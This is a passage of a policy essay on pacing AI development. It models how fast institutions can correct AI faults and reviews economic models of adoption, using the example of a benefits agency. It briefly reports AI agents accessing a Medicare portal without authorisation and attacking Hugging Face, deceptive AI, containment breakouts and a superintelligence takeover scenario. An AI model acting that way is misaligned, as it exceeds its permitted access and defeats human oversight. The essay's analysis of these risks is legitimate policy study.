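The right remedy depends on the failure. Skipping upgrades gives the agency time to use its findings, but if undiscovered refusals are piling up, it needs faster audits or a more accurate assistant. Someone who holds the process view may prefer these remedies to slowing AI, but cannot rule out slowing in advance without good reason to think another remedy will be enough.

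In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" that partly fits this commitment. They wrote that society may need the option to buy time, and asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. One signatory, an OpenAI employee who posts as @viemccoy, thinks that alignment is not something people solve once, and opposes stopping AI. Signing the letter is consistent with that view, because a person can want the ability to slow AI down without wanting to halt it. The letter does not specify a threshold for using the tools.

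In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Holden Karnofsky (2024) describes a developer promising to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay deployment or development if they are not ready. His main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. People can accept the promise whether they expect such a model soon or never. Someone who holds the process view needs a different condition, based on how far institutions lag behind as well as what a model can do. The agency's assistant, for example, might have no dangerous capabilities while unread appeals piled up.

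### Is a conditional commitment empty?

A critic could reply that a promise to slow AI when correction falls behind is empty if nobody ever declares that it has fallen behind. Someone who found a reason every year to say that it hadn't would act the same as someone who had promised nothing.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* gives the objection some support. It describes conditions for a pause that people might have written in 2020, such as AI that appears deceptive, breaks out of containment in a toy example or shows some ability to act as an agent. AI systems have since met or nearly met all of these conditions, and development has continued. The post proposes that developers now act as if they had made those commitments.

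This is weak evidence that people break conditional commitments, because nobody had made these commitments. An author who picks conditions afterwards also already knows which ones AI has met. Some of the conditions might also have been poor, since the ability to act as an agent is part of what makes current systems useful. But the example shows how easily people get used to things that might once have alarmed them, which is a good reason to write thresholds down early.

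The objection is stronger against Amodei's promise to stop if he came to believe safe AI was impossible. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi finds no explanation of how Amodei would discover this. thezvi also worries that companies could game the risk reports Amodei wants the law to require, and writes that outside evaluators working inside the labs have not received the full access they were supposed to get. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* raises a similar doubt about plans to stop just before superintelligence, because people might not recognise the danger or might not cooperate once they did.

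The objection is weaker if an outsider measures the lag, and weaker still if the remedy takes effect by default. For example, the agency could announce that it will skip its next upgrade unless an independent auditor certifies by 1 March that findings about each model arrive at least a month before its replacement. Without the certificate, the agency would skip the upgrade, and nobody would have to declare that correction had failed. The drawback is that the agency would sometimes skip an upgrade just because the auditor was late.

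Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer, so that protections start when tests show a dangerous capability is near. A threshold for lag could have a buffer too, long enough for the agency to hire and train new auditors before the lag becomes intolerable.

A commitment can also go untriggered because things are going well. Even if the condition is never met, measuring the lag and keeping a remedy ready cost money from the first day, and a government or company that does neither has already broken the commitment.

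### Whether the three claims differ

The constitutive, instrumental and epistemic claims lead to different versions of this commitment. Suppose the agency's supplier halves the assistant's error rate to one in a hundred, while audits still take six months. About 600 wrongful refusals would then be undiscovered at any moment, instead of 1,200. Under the instrumental claim, this improves alignment, because correction matters only for the fit it produces. Someone who holds this claim can count better models as a remedy, and so might sometimes have a reason to speed up capability growth. Under the constitutive claim, the better model alone does not improve alignment, because nobody finds or corrects faults any faster. Someone who holds that claim has a reason to protect the practice of correction even when outcomes are good.

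The epistemic claim has weaker implications for pace. If audits are six months behind, nobody is entitled to say that the agency's current model is aligned, but this doesn't show that the model is harming anyone or that the agency should stop using it. To conclude that the agency should stop, one must also believe that people should not rely on systems they cannot show to be aligned. That belief is the strictest commitment, because it makes a lack of recent evidence enough to require a remedy, even if no one has found a fault.

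## When correction keeps up with change

The argument for slowing AI requires corrections to follow changes within a tolerable lag. A small model can illustrate what that takes. Its numbers are invented because nobody has measured these quantities for a real institution.

### The agency's backlog

Let m be the misfit that nobody has corrected yet. New misfit appears at a rate g, and institutions correct it at a rate of k times whatever is outstanding. The backlog then changes at the rate

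dm/dt = g − km.

At the benefits agency, m is the number of people still waiting for money after a wrongful refusal. g is the number of new wrongful refusals each month, and it rises if the agency gives the assistant more claims or installs a model that makes more mistakes. The speed of audits, appeals and repairs determines k. The average wait is 1/k, so if k is 0.5 a month, a wrongly refused claimant waits two months on average.

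While g and k stay constant, the backlog settles at g/k, the level where corrections match new wrongful refusals. In the earlier example, the assistant wrongly refused 200 people a month and audits took six months, so k is one sixth and the backlog is again 1,200 people. If M is the largest backlog the agency can tolerate, the rate condition is g/k ≤ M, or g ≤ kM. An agency that corrects wrongful refusals twice as fast can therefore tolerate twice as many new ones a month.

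Counting people in units of 200 keeps the numbers small and makes g equal to 1. If the agency has sped up its audits so that k is 0.5, the backlog settles at 2 units, or 400 people. That is well below the 5 units, or 1,000 people, that we assume it can tolerate.

Suppose the agency keeps extending the assistant to new benefits and regions, so that g doubles every four months. The backlog soon approaches g/(k + r), where r is the monthly growth rate of g. This rate is about 0.17 when g doubles every four months and 0.09 when it doubles every eight. The table shows how long the backlog takes to pass 5, starting from 2.

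| New misfit, g | Correction, k | Backlog passes 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 | 0.5 | Never (stays at 2) |
| Doubles every 4 months | 0.5 | After about 7 months |
| Doubles every 4 months | Doubled once, to 1 | After about 10 months |
| Doubles every 8 months | 0.5 | After about 12 months |
| Doubles every 8 months | Doubled once, to 1 | After 19 to 20 months |
| Doubles every 4 months | Doubles every 4 months | Never (stays at 2) |

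If exponential growth is slower, the backlog still passes the limit, only later. The agency gains five months if g doubles every eight months instead of every four. A one-off reform also only delays this. Doubling k once gains at most one doubling time of g, because by then twice as many refusals are arriving.

Slowing change and reforming institutions also help each other. Doubling k gains about three months when g doubles every four months, and about seven when g doubles every eight. People who want better institutions therefore have a reason to want slower change, and people who want slower change have a reason to use the extra time to improve institutions.

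In this model, the backlog stays bounded permanently only if g stops growing or k keeps growing as fast as g. The second would be hard for an agency. If k has to double every four months, the average wait must fall from two months to about a week after one year, and to about a day after two. Many accelerationists hope that AI itself will speed up correction this much.

The backlog is also a poor warning sign. When g doubles every four months and k stays at 0.5, the backlog after six months is about 4.2, still within the agency's limit of 5. But g has by then reached 2.8, so even if it stopped growing that day, the backlog would pass the limit six or seven weeks later and level off at about 5.7. To stay within the limit, the agency would have to stop the growth shortly after the fifth month, when g reaches 2.5. Someone who commits to acting when correction falls behind should therefore set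 the threshold on g/k and not just on the backlog.

### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out sudden failures. A single faulty upgrade could wrongly refuse 2,000 people in a week, which would exceed the limit immediately, however low g had been. The model also treats every refusal as repairable, so it leaves out irreversible harm, and it counts only misfit that somebody will eventually find.

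The model's most generous assumption is that the agency corrects more wrongful refusals whenever more are outstanding. An agency with a fixed number of auditors can't do this. Suppose 500 wrongful refusals arrive each month. If the agency corrects half of the outstanding refusals each month (k = 0.5), the backlog settles at 1,000. If its auditors can correct at most 400 a month, the backlog grows by 100 every month.

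### Critical rates in biology and climate science

Evolutionary biologists have studied a similar problem for decades. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013) reviews models in which the best value of a trait moves steadily as the environment changes. For example, the best date for a bird to lay its eggs might get earlier as springs get warmer. The population falls behind at first. The further behind it is, the more strongly natural selection acts on it, until it evolves as fast as the environment changes and the gap stays constant. Above a critical rate of change, the gap is so large that deaths outnumber births and the population dies out.

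In *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient*, the critical rate of environmental change equals a measure of the strength of selection times the largest lag a population can survive, just as the agency's highest tolerable g equals k times M. *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change* calculates the critical rate from quantities that include the population's genetic variance and the number of offspring per parent. Kopp and Matuszewski think populations can usually sustain genetic change of no more than about a tenth of a standard deviation per generation. Nobody has a comparable estimate for courts or regulators.

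The biology also suggests that the agency's model understates the risk. A shrinking population loses genetic variation, so it adapts more slowly. Extinction usually follows quickly. In the agency's terms, k falls as m rises. This could also happen in an overloaded office if experienced auditors resign or spend their days answering complaints.

The comparison with evolving populations is weaker on whether recovery is possible. A large population can shrink after a single sudden change and then recover, but Kopp and Matuszewski write that a population that falls behind a steadily moving target gets no chance to catch up. People, however, can change both the pace of AI and the institutions that correct it, while a population cannot slow climate change or redesign how it evolves.

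Climate scientists call a similar failure rate-induced tipping. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) describes a system that is always pulled towards a resting state while changing conditions move that state. If the resting state moves at a steady speed, the system follows with a lag equal to that speed divided by the strength of the pull. Once the lag reaches a set distance, the system "tips" and stops following. With a single variable, the equation is the same as the agency's.

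*Rate-Induced Tipping* (2021) distinguishes two ways a system can tip, or change abruptly. Some systems tip once conditions pass a critical level, however slowly they get there. Others have no such level and tip only if conditions change too fast. AI may pose both kinds of danger. A model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon would be dangerous even if developers had taken fifty years to build it, and checking whether correction keeps up with change would not reveal that danger.

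Ashwin and colleagues also give an example in which the pull weakens as the system moves away from its resting state. If the tipping distance is the full distance to the point of no return, the simple equation gives a critical speed four times the true one. If correction also weakens under load, g ≤ kM will overstate how much change an institution can tolerate.

There may not be a single critical speed. According to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), the threshold is less distinct when a system normally cycles or behaves chaotically, and faster change does not always make tipping more likely. Public institutions also have cycles, such as budgets and elections, so the same surge of new faults might overwhelm an agency in one year and not in another. This is another reason to leave a buffer below any threshold.

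### How fast AI is changing

Nobody measures g directly, so people usually cite figures for capability growth instead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason step by step. Models without such reasoning have gained 6 points a year. In an analysis that Epoch AI extended back to 2021, the pace nearly doubled around April 2024, from about 8 to about 15 points a year, although the earliest estimates are very uncertain.

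The scale of the index is arbitrary. Globaia, which charts the data, explains that Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Earlier scores can also shift by a few points when Epoch adds new results.

The other common measure is the length of task that AI can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures task length by how long a human expert needs, and defines an AI agent's 50 per cent time horizon as the length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. METR bases its estimates on over a hundred software tasks. METR (2026) found that this horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of a little over four months for the horizon at 80 per cent reliability.

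These figures have several weaknesses. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and in March 2026 it corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to a fifth. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest models had reached that limit by May. The horizon therefore cannot show whether progress sped up or slowed in the second half of 2026.

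The doubling time also depends on whether models can write out their reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them do so. Under that restriction, leading models such as GPT-5.5 succeed half the time on questions that take people about three minutes, and this time horizon has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. The agency's backlog would pass its limit after about five and a half months if g doubled every 89 days, and after about 18 months if g doubled once a year.

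A larger difficulty is that the same progress can look steady or exponential, depending on the measure. The Epoch index rises in a straight line. METR's horizon grows exponentially, so Epoch AI takes its logarithm, which is roughly linear, before comparing it with other measures. If every extra index point adds the same amount of new misfit, g is constant and an institution with a fixed k can keep up. If new misfit grows in proportion to the length of tasks people hand over to AI, g doubles every few months and no fixed k is enough. Nobody has shown which is closer to the truth.

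Figures for computing power don't settle this either. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, which they get by multiplying the yearly gains from cheaper hardware (1.5 times), more investment (2.5 times) and better algorithms (3 times), then rounding down. They think the resulting growth in capability could be linear, exponential or anything in between. If AI speeds up AI research enough, the doubling time could shrink, and then even an institution that doubled k every four months would eventually fall behind.

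The falling cost of AI can also raise g by increasing adoption. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year.

### How fast institutions respond

No index comparable to Epoch's tracks correction, so the evidence is limited to individual cases. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. A parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October, 110 days after the access.

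The company took between six and eleven weeks to discover the incident, depending on when in August it found out, and then between ten days and six weeks to tell the government. Better monitoring would have shortened the first delay, and a legal deadline for reporting incidents could have shortened the second.

The European Union's AI Act is an example of slow rule-making. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of its duties were due to apply two years later, including those for "high-risk" uses such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before that deadline, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The shorter delay is sixteen months, during which the time horizon would double five times on METR's fastest estimate.

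Neither case measures k, the rate at which institutions work through all their outstanding faults. The Medicare dates concern one incident, and even an average over many would overstate the speed of correction because it would leave out undiscovered faults. Incidents that reach a parliament, however, are probably harder to deal with than ordinary ones, which developers may fix within hours. Telling a government about an incident does not repair its cause, and a hearing may not lead to a repair.

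The European dates are an even less direct measure of k, because they record when duties begin, not when anyone corrects a fault. Companies may prepare early, or ignore the duties once they apply. Legislators may also have had good reasons for the delay, such as allowing time to write the technical standards that companies need in order to comply. Still, the postponement shows that an institution may move more slowly than it planned.

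Kim (2026), in *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*, models institutional lag using the Act's original timetable. In the model, technology and regulation each spread along an S-shaped curve, and the social burden is the area between the curves while technology is ahead. Regulation starts 20 months after the release of ChatGPT and takes two years to roll out. Starting a year earlier reduces the burden by 64 per cent, while halving the rollout to one year reduces it by 30 per cent. Kim concludes that governments should start early with provisional rules rather than wait for perfect ones.

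Part of this result comes from how Kim defines the curves. The midpoint of regulation is the starting date plus half the length of the rollout, so starting a year earlier moves the midpoint a full year earlier, while shortening the rollout by a year moves it six months earlier. Kim's paper does not cover the postponement. If the rollout instead lasts until December 2027, the same equations give a burden about 45 per cent higher.

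Kim presents the figures as structural trends, not predictions. They cannot show whether correction keeps up with AI in the long run, because the model's technology curve flattens, reaching more than 90 per cent of its final level within three years of ChatGPT's release. Regulation in the model therefore always catches up eventually.

### The best speed of adoption

Levy Yeyati (2026) addresses the trade-off between speed and institutions more directly in *Too Fast to Adjust*, a February working paper from Universidad Torcuato Di Tella. The paper uses a model of the labour market to study how fast firms should adopt AI if the amount of work they eventually automate is fixed. In the model, workers who lose routine jobs enter a retraining queue. Each year some find other work, at a rate that depends on institutions such as training programmes, and some give up and leave the labour force for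 good. Long queues and low wages make more workers give up.

Faster adoption puts the same number of displaced workers into the queue over a shorter time. In one comparison, firms eventually automate 35 per cent of tasks. In the long run, 93.2 per cent of the working-age population remains in the labour force if job losses peak after 20 years, but 85.3 per cent if they peak after three. Individual firms have no reason to take this into account, because each adds only a little to a queue that all displaced workers share.

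The best speed in the model is therefore greater than zero but slower than the speed firms choose, and stronger retraining institutions raise it. Levy Yeyati concludes that governments should invest in retraining and then let adoption speed up. The agency's model works similarly, since doubling k doubles the new misfit the agency can tolerate. On this account, a preference for slower AI depends on how strong institutions are, and somebody who favours slowing today could consistently favour faster adoption once institutions improve.

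The paper's numbers are much less convincing than its mechanism. It puts the optimal adoption speed at 0.36 and compares this with a market speed of 0.90 that it calls illustrative. But its table of realistic values, based on surveys of AI adoption, runs from 0.3 to 0.6. At the bottom of that range, firms are already adopting AI more slowly than is optimal.

The case for slowing also depends heavily on how bad it is for someone to leave the labour force permanently. In Levy Yeyati's example, total labour income is higher under fast adoption for about 76 years and ends up only 0.7 per cent lower. Fast adoption comes out worse mainly because permanent exit is given a social cost five times that of unemployment. According to the paper's table, this cost should be chosen to match the gap between the market speed and the best speed. But the model is supposed to reveal that gap, so choosing the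 cost to match it would make the argument circular.

Levy Yeyati acknowledges that the main version of the model overstates the case for intervention because it leaves out the way higher output raises wages. It also leaves out new kinds of work, and in an extension that adds them, the best speed is higher when new tasks are created faster. Levy Yeyati also assumes that wages don't affect how quickly active jobseekers retrain, and that people who leave the labour force never return. If many did return, rushing would do less lasting damage.

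The retraining queue has almost the same equation as the agency's backlog, but people can leave the queue by finding work or by giving up. Both make it shorter, so an observer who saw only its length could mistake people giving up for successful retraining. The agency could make the same mistake if claimants stopped appealing because appeals took too long. To measure k, it has to count the people it has paid.

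## Learning from use and learning by waiting

The model of the agency's backlog counts only faults that somebody eventually finds, and it doesn't specify how they find them. People who see alignment as an ongoing process usually accept that society has to learn about AI's harms as it goes. Holding back delays that learning if harms come to light only when people use a system, so the need to learn isn't necessarily a reason for caution. Economists have modelled both learning from use and learning by waiting, and the best speed depends on how people learn and on whether they can undo adoption.

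### When time brings the news

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how fast an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but may turn out to have many harmful uses. The paper calls this outcome a disaster. Each sector can use the old technology or the new one, which improves faster. If the disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. For example, schools might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that chatbots harmed learning.

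In this model, people learn by waiting. Every year without a disaster makes them more confident that none is coming, and their confidence grows at the same rate no matter how many sectors have adopted the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume this for simplicity, but they also argue that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread.

A sector should adopt once the gain from using the new technology today exceeds

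μ × λ × η × (the lasting loss if the sector is stuck),

where μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive if so, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. As quiet years pass, μ falls and the new technology pulls further ahead of the old one. Sectors with little potential for damage therefore adopt first and the most dangerous ones last. The best path usually starts slowly and speeds up later.

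In their illustration, the chance of a disaster starts at 20 per cent and the expected wait, if one is coming, is 20 years. Half of the sectors would be stuck, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2 per cent a year and the new one by either 2.6 or 3.8 per cent. Their formula then gives these levels of adoption:

| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | Best adoption, 2.6% growth | Best adoption, 3.8% growth |
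|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | None | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

Full adoption takes about 40 years with slower growth and almost 60 with faster growth. The faster-growing technology spreads more slowly for two reasons. Damage in the model is proportional to the technology's productivity, so a technology that improves faster also does more harm if it goes wrong. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a delay of a few years loses little by comparison.

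This result holds only if the damage would be large. If the damage would be smaller than what the sector produces with the new technology, faster growth means faster adoption. But when the size of the damage is unknown, any chance that it is large makes the best delay longer.

The figures also depend heavily on the discount rate, which is how much less people value future output than present output. Acemoglu and Lensman set it at 4 per cent, barely above the faster growth rate of 3.8 per cent. At that growth rate, a stuck sector's future losses are worth 500 times this year's loss, compared with about 71 times when growth is 2.6 per cent. With a discount rate of 5 per cent, the same formula gives full adoption after about 36 years with slower growth and about 32 with faster growth, so faster growth now shortens the wait instead of lengthening it. The argument for gradual adoption still holds,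 but the claim that faster progress calls for slower adoption is much less secure.

In the model, unregulated firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order. For instance, AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but still profitable for social media platforms. A government could correct this with sector-specific taxes, or it could bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until the risk has fallen.

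### When use brings the news

In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) objects to the assumption that people learn at the same rate whether or not they use AI. According to *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of the article, he thinks the harms from misinformation, disrupted education and job losses are hard to assess without real deployment. If so, a pause would teach people little about these harms, and faster adoption would reveal them sooner.

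His model has two periods. In the first, society chooses how much AI to adopt, from nothing (0) to every possible use (1). Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b per period and, if AI turns out to be harmful, also does damage d, which is larger than b. AI is harmful with probability μ. The discount factor δ is the weight people give to the second period. If AI is harmful, society discovers this by the second period with probability x, the level of adoption in the first period, so adopting half of the possible uses gives an even chance of discovery.

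Suppose b = 1, d = 4, μ = 0.2 and δ = 0.9. The expected damage from a unit of adoption is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which leaves an expected net benefit of 0.2. So if nobody could learn anything, society should adopt fully in both periods, for a total of 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.38.

Now let people learn from use, and let them abandon AI without cost if they discover harm. There is an 80 per cent chance that AI is harmless, in which case full use in the second period brings 1. If AI is harmful, people either discover it and stop, which brings 0, or miss it and carry on, which brings 1 − 4 = −3. They miss it with probability 1 − x. The expected value of the second period is

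0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × (1 − x) × 3 = 0.2 + 0.6x.

After discounting this and adding the first period's 0.2x, the total is

0.2x + 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.6x) = 0.18 + 0.74x.

The total rises until x = 1, so full adoption now is best, and it is worth 0.92. Each unit of adoption adds 0.74, of which 0.2 is its immediate net benefit and 0.54 is the value of what people learn.

The information can even justify adopting AI that people expect to do net harm at first. Full adoption reveals any harm by the second period, so it is worthwhile as long as b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b is positive, or

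μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb) = 1.9 / 4.9, about 39 per cent.

Without learning, the limit would be b/d, or 25 per cent. Gans's draft of January 2024 prints the denominator as d − δb, which would raise the limit to 61 per cent. That must be a misprint, because the draft's own algebra gives d + δb, and at a probability of 50 per cent full adoption would lose 1 in the first period and gain only 0.45 in the second.

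If adoption is irreversible, people who discover harm cannot abandon the uses they have already adopted. They discover it with probability 0.2x, and then x units each lose 3 in the second period. That subtracts 0.9 × 0.2x × 3x = 0.54x² from the total, which becomes

0.18 + 0.74x − 0.54x².

An extra unit of adoption now adds 0.74 − 1.08x, which reaches zero when x is about 0.69. The best choice is to adopt about 69 per cent of possible uses, for a total of 0.43. (The draft's printed solution would give 94 per cent, but its later expression for the gain from extra adoption agrees with 69.)

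Finally, keep adoption irreversible but let people learn by waiting, with an even chance of discovering harmful AI by the second period whatever the level of use. Someone who adopted nothing in the first period could expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 in the second. Anyone who adopted x units risks being stuck with them. The chance of discovering harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so this risk costs 0.1 × 3x = 0.3x. The total is

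0.2x + 0.9 × (0.5 − 0.3x) = 0.45 − 0.07x,

which is highest at x = 0. Society should adopt nothing now and decide in the second period.

| | Learning from use | Learning by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible adoption | Adopt 100% now (worth 0.92) | Adopt 100% now (worth 0.65) |
| Irreversible adoption | Adopt about 69% now (worth 0.43) | Adopt nothing now (worth 0.45) |

The benefit, damage and probability of harm are the same in every cell, so people who agree on all three can still disagree about speed. The recommendation to wait also depends on the assumed 50 per cent chance that waiting would reveal harmful AI. If that chance were below 37 per cent, full adoption now would be best, even though nobody could undo it.

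Learning from use doesn't always favour speed either. When adoption is irreversible, learning from use lowers an optimist's best level of adoption from 100 per cent to 69 per cent. Somebody slightly more pessimistic, who puts the probability of harm at 26 per cent, would adopt nothing without the chance to learn, because the expected net benefit is just below zero. But if they can learn from use, their best level of adoption is about 47 per cent.

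### What makes adoption reversible

Gans considers only adoption that people can undo entirely or not at all. Acemoglu and Lensman allow for a chance that people can't undo it, which they set at one half in their illustration. In Gans's example, full adoption now is still best at that chance, whether people learn by waiting or from use. It stops being best only if the chance is above about 74 per cent when people learn by waiting, or about 69 per cent when they learn from use. Much of the disagreement about speed is therefore about how hard AI is to remove once people depend on it.

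The benefits agency has some control over how reversible its use of the assistant is. If it keeps enough officials who can decide claims by hand, it can switch the assistant off on the day an audit finds a serious fault. If it dismisses them, it has to hire and train replacements before it can switch the assistant off. Slow decision-making can have the same effect even when the technology is easy to remove, because an agency that needs two years to act on a finding will keep using the assistant for those two years.

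Gans also recommends funding kinds of AI that few people use yet, so that people have something to switch to if the dominant kind proves harmful. He cites research on nuclear power, where early choices that served military purposes influenced which reactors were built later, making them somewhat less safe and efficient than they could have been.

Another remedy is to limit the damage, for instance with better cybersecurity or income support for people who lose their jobs. When people learn from use and can reverse adoption, limiting the damage makes learning less valuable. If such measures halved d from 4 to 2 in the example, the value of the information from each unit of adoption would fall from 0.54 to 0.18. The immediate net benefit of each unit would rise from 0.2 to 0.6, so full adoption would still be best, but mostly because of this immediate benefit.

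### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

People usually learn from use and from waiting at the same time, and a developer often knows more than its regulator. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) presents a model with both features. In each period, a developer decides how far to scale up a technology, by developing it further or deploying it more widely, and nobody can later scale it back down. The technology is either good or bad for society, and both scaling it up and the passage of time provide information about which it is.

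An adaptive speed limit is a ceiling on scale that depends, in each period, on what the regulator has learned by then. The developer can do as it likes below the ceiling and pays nothing, but it may not exceed the ceiling. The ceiling never falls, because the technology cannot be scaled down, but bad news can stop it from rising. The regulator sets the ceiling by working out how fast she would scale the technology up if she controlled it herself and had only her own information.

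A ministry could impose something similar on the benefits agency. It might let the assistant handle 10 per cent of claims from January, and raise the ceiling to 40 per cent in July if the first audits find no more errors than officials make. If they find more, the ceiling stays at 10. (The ministry could also lower it, since officials can take claims back from the assistant.)

Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that a speed limit set in this way gives society the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the developer learns privately and however its interests diverge from society's within the model's assumptions. They compare the limit with a wide range of policies, including taxes that vary with scale and time. If the developer knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no policy beats the regulator's own plan. A developer that knows more may choose to stay below the limit because it has had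 bad news or wants to wait for more information. Because the developer takes risks more readily than society would, society also gains whenever the developer holds back.

The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will stick to the policy. A developer that expects a rule to change may try to influence the change, for example by stopping early to win a concession. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that if there are finitely many levels of technology, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both has the full guarantee and would never give the regulator reason to replace it later.

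Both theorems assume that the developer gains disproportionately if the technology succeeds, or suffers less than society if it fails, so they don't cover a developer that is more cautious than society. The standard is also demanding, and a regulator with good evidence about how developers learn might get better results on average from a different rule with a weaker guarantee. The regulator must also be able to observe how far the developer has scaled up, which is difficult when capabilities grow inside a company. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

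An adaptive speed limit doesn't necessarily slow AI development, because if the regulator's evidence is good enough, the ceiling will be higher than the developer wants to go. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause now looks premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from scaling them up. They also think society may still be some way from needing any policy action. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Under an adaptive limit, a regulator would have had to decide whether that attack was a reason to stop raising the ceiling.

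They also mention that institutions and safety research may need time to reduce the harm, which is a reason to limit speed that doesn't depend on learning. If bad technology can become good in this way, but less easily at a large scale, an adaptive speed limit still gives the best guarantee.

### Harms that appear after years

Some harms appear only after people have used a technology for a long time. *The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) models workers who become skilled by doing their jobs. AI makes them more productive immediately but may slow the growth of their skills. With realistic parameter values, the model's economy has both a highly skilled group and a low-skilled group that depends entirely on AI. Even a planner who accounts for the side effects that individual workers ignore does not eliminate the trap.

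Suppose officials at the benefits agency gradually lose the ability to judge claims, and this takes five years to notice. The agency would not discover the problem any sooner by installing the assistant in every office than by installing it in one. With the assistant in every office, officials everywhere would have lost the skill by the time anybody found out, and the agency needs those officials both to check the assistant and to replace it. The agency would not discover the problem by banning the assistant everywhere either.

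The agency would do better to use the assistant in a few offices for five years and hold back elsewhere. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest such experiments in a few sectors as a subject for future research. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models regulation under uncertainty, and Gans notes that testing in that model can reveal harm with almost no adoption. The other offices would give up five years of benefits, which could be a large loss if the assistant turned out to be harmless.

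A short pause can be the worst choice when a harm is slow to appear. In Gans's example, if no finding can arrive before the second period, full adoption now is worth 0.38 and waiting one period is worth 0.18. Waiting is worth less because people would give up the benefits of the first period and then face the same choice, knowing no more than before.

A good safety record is also less reassuring when harms are slow to appear. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, ten years without a disaster lower the estimated chance of one from 20 per cent to 13, because a disaster that is coming could arrive at any time. If it could not appear before the tenth year, those ten years would provide no evidence, and the estimate should stay at 20 per cent.

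### Harms that appear only at scale

Other harms depend on how many people use a technology. Gans argues that tests before release can find the direct effects of AI but not what happens once everyone has adapted to it. A new social media algorithm, for instance, may seem harmless in a short trial but change how people behave once it is widely used. Großmann gives a similar example, in which AI-written applications could overwhelm institutions. One applicant who uses AI does no harm, and a trial with fifty would probably not reveal the problem.

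Gans assumes that the chance of discovering harm rises steadily with use. Suppose instead that harm is invisible until adoption reaches some level s, and that people are then certain to notice it. With the same figures and irreversible adoption, stopping at s is worth 0.72 − 0.34s, while staying just below it is worth 0.18 + 0.2s. Stopping at s is better whenever s is less than 1, because people learn nothing if they adopt less and only lock themselves in further if they adopt more. Society should therefore adopt just enough now to make any harm visible, whether that takes 10 per cent adoption or 80 per cent.

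Nobody knows the level in advance. If a trial at 10 per cent finds nothing, AI may be harmless or the trial may have been too small. Raising adoption in steps, as developers do in a staged release, limits how far it overshoots the level. But each step has to last long enough for people to notice any harm that has become visible.

Places that adopt AI early can also let others learn by waiting. If one country puts AI into all of its benefit offices, other countries can watch the results before adopting it themselves. But they can't all wait for each other, and what goes wrong in one country's offices may not go wrong in another's.

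### A first failure that nobody can correct

In these models, somebody is always left to act on what people have learned. After a disaster in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society goes back to the old technology wherever it can. Economic Policy presents their case for slowing as holding at least for risks short of human extinction. These models don't cover the situation Shapira expects with superintelligence, in which people have no chance to correct a mistake because AI systems have taken control of the computers and institutions needed to stop those systems.

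Learning from use loses its value when a failure is final. In Gans's example, each unit of adoption was worth an extra 0.54 because people who discovered harm could avoid it in the second period. After a final failure, there is no later harm left to avoid. Limiting the scale of use may not help either. Gans assumes that damage rises with use, but a single system might be enough to cause a failure of this kind, so a small trial could be as dangerous as a full release.

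A record without disasters is also a poor guide to whether development should continue. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies a developer that learns only by developing a technology further. When harm comes as a rare, extreme event, such as a pandemic caused by biotechnology, every step without one makes the developer more optimistic. In the worst case, the developer stays just optimistic enough to continue when society would rather stop. Under some policies, including a tax that rises in proportion to development, society's potential losses have no upper limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend a ceiling on development that stays fixed however optimistic the developer becomes, or one that changes only with the regulator's own evidence.

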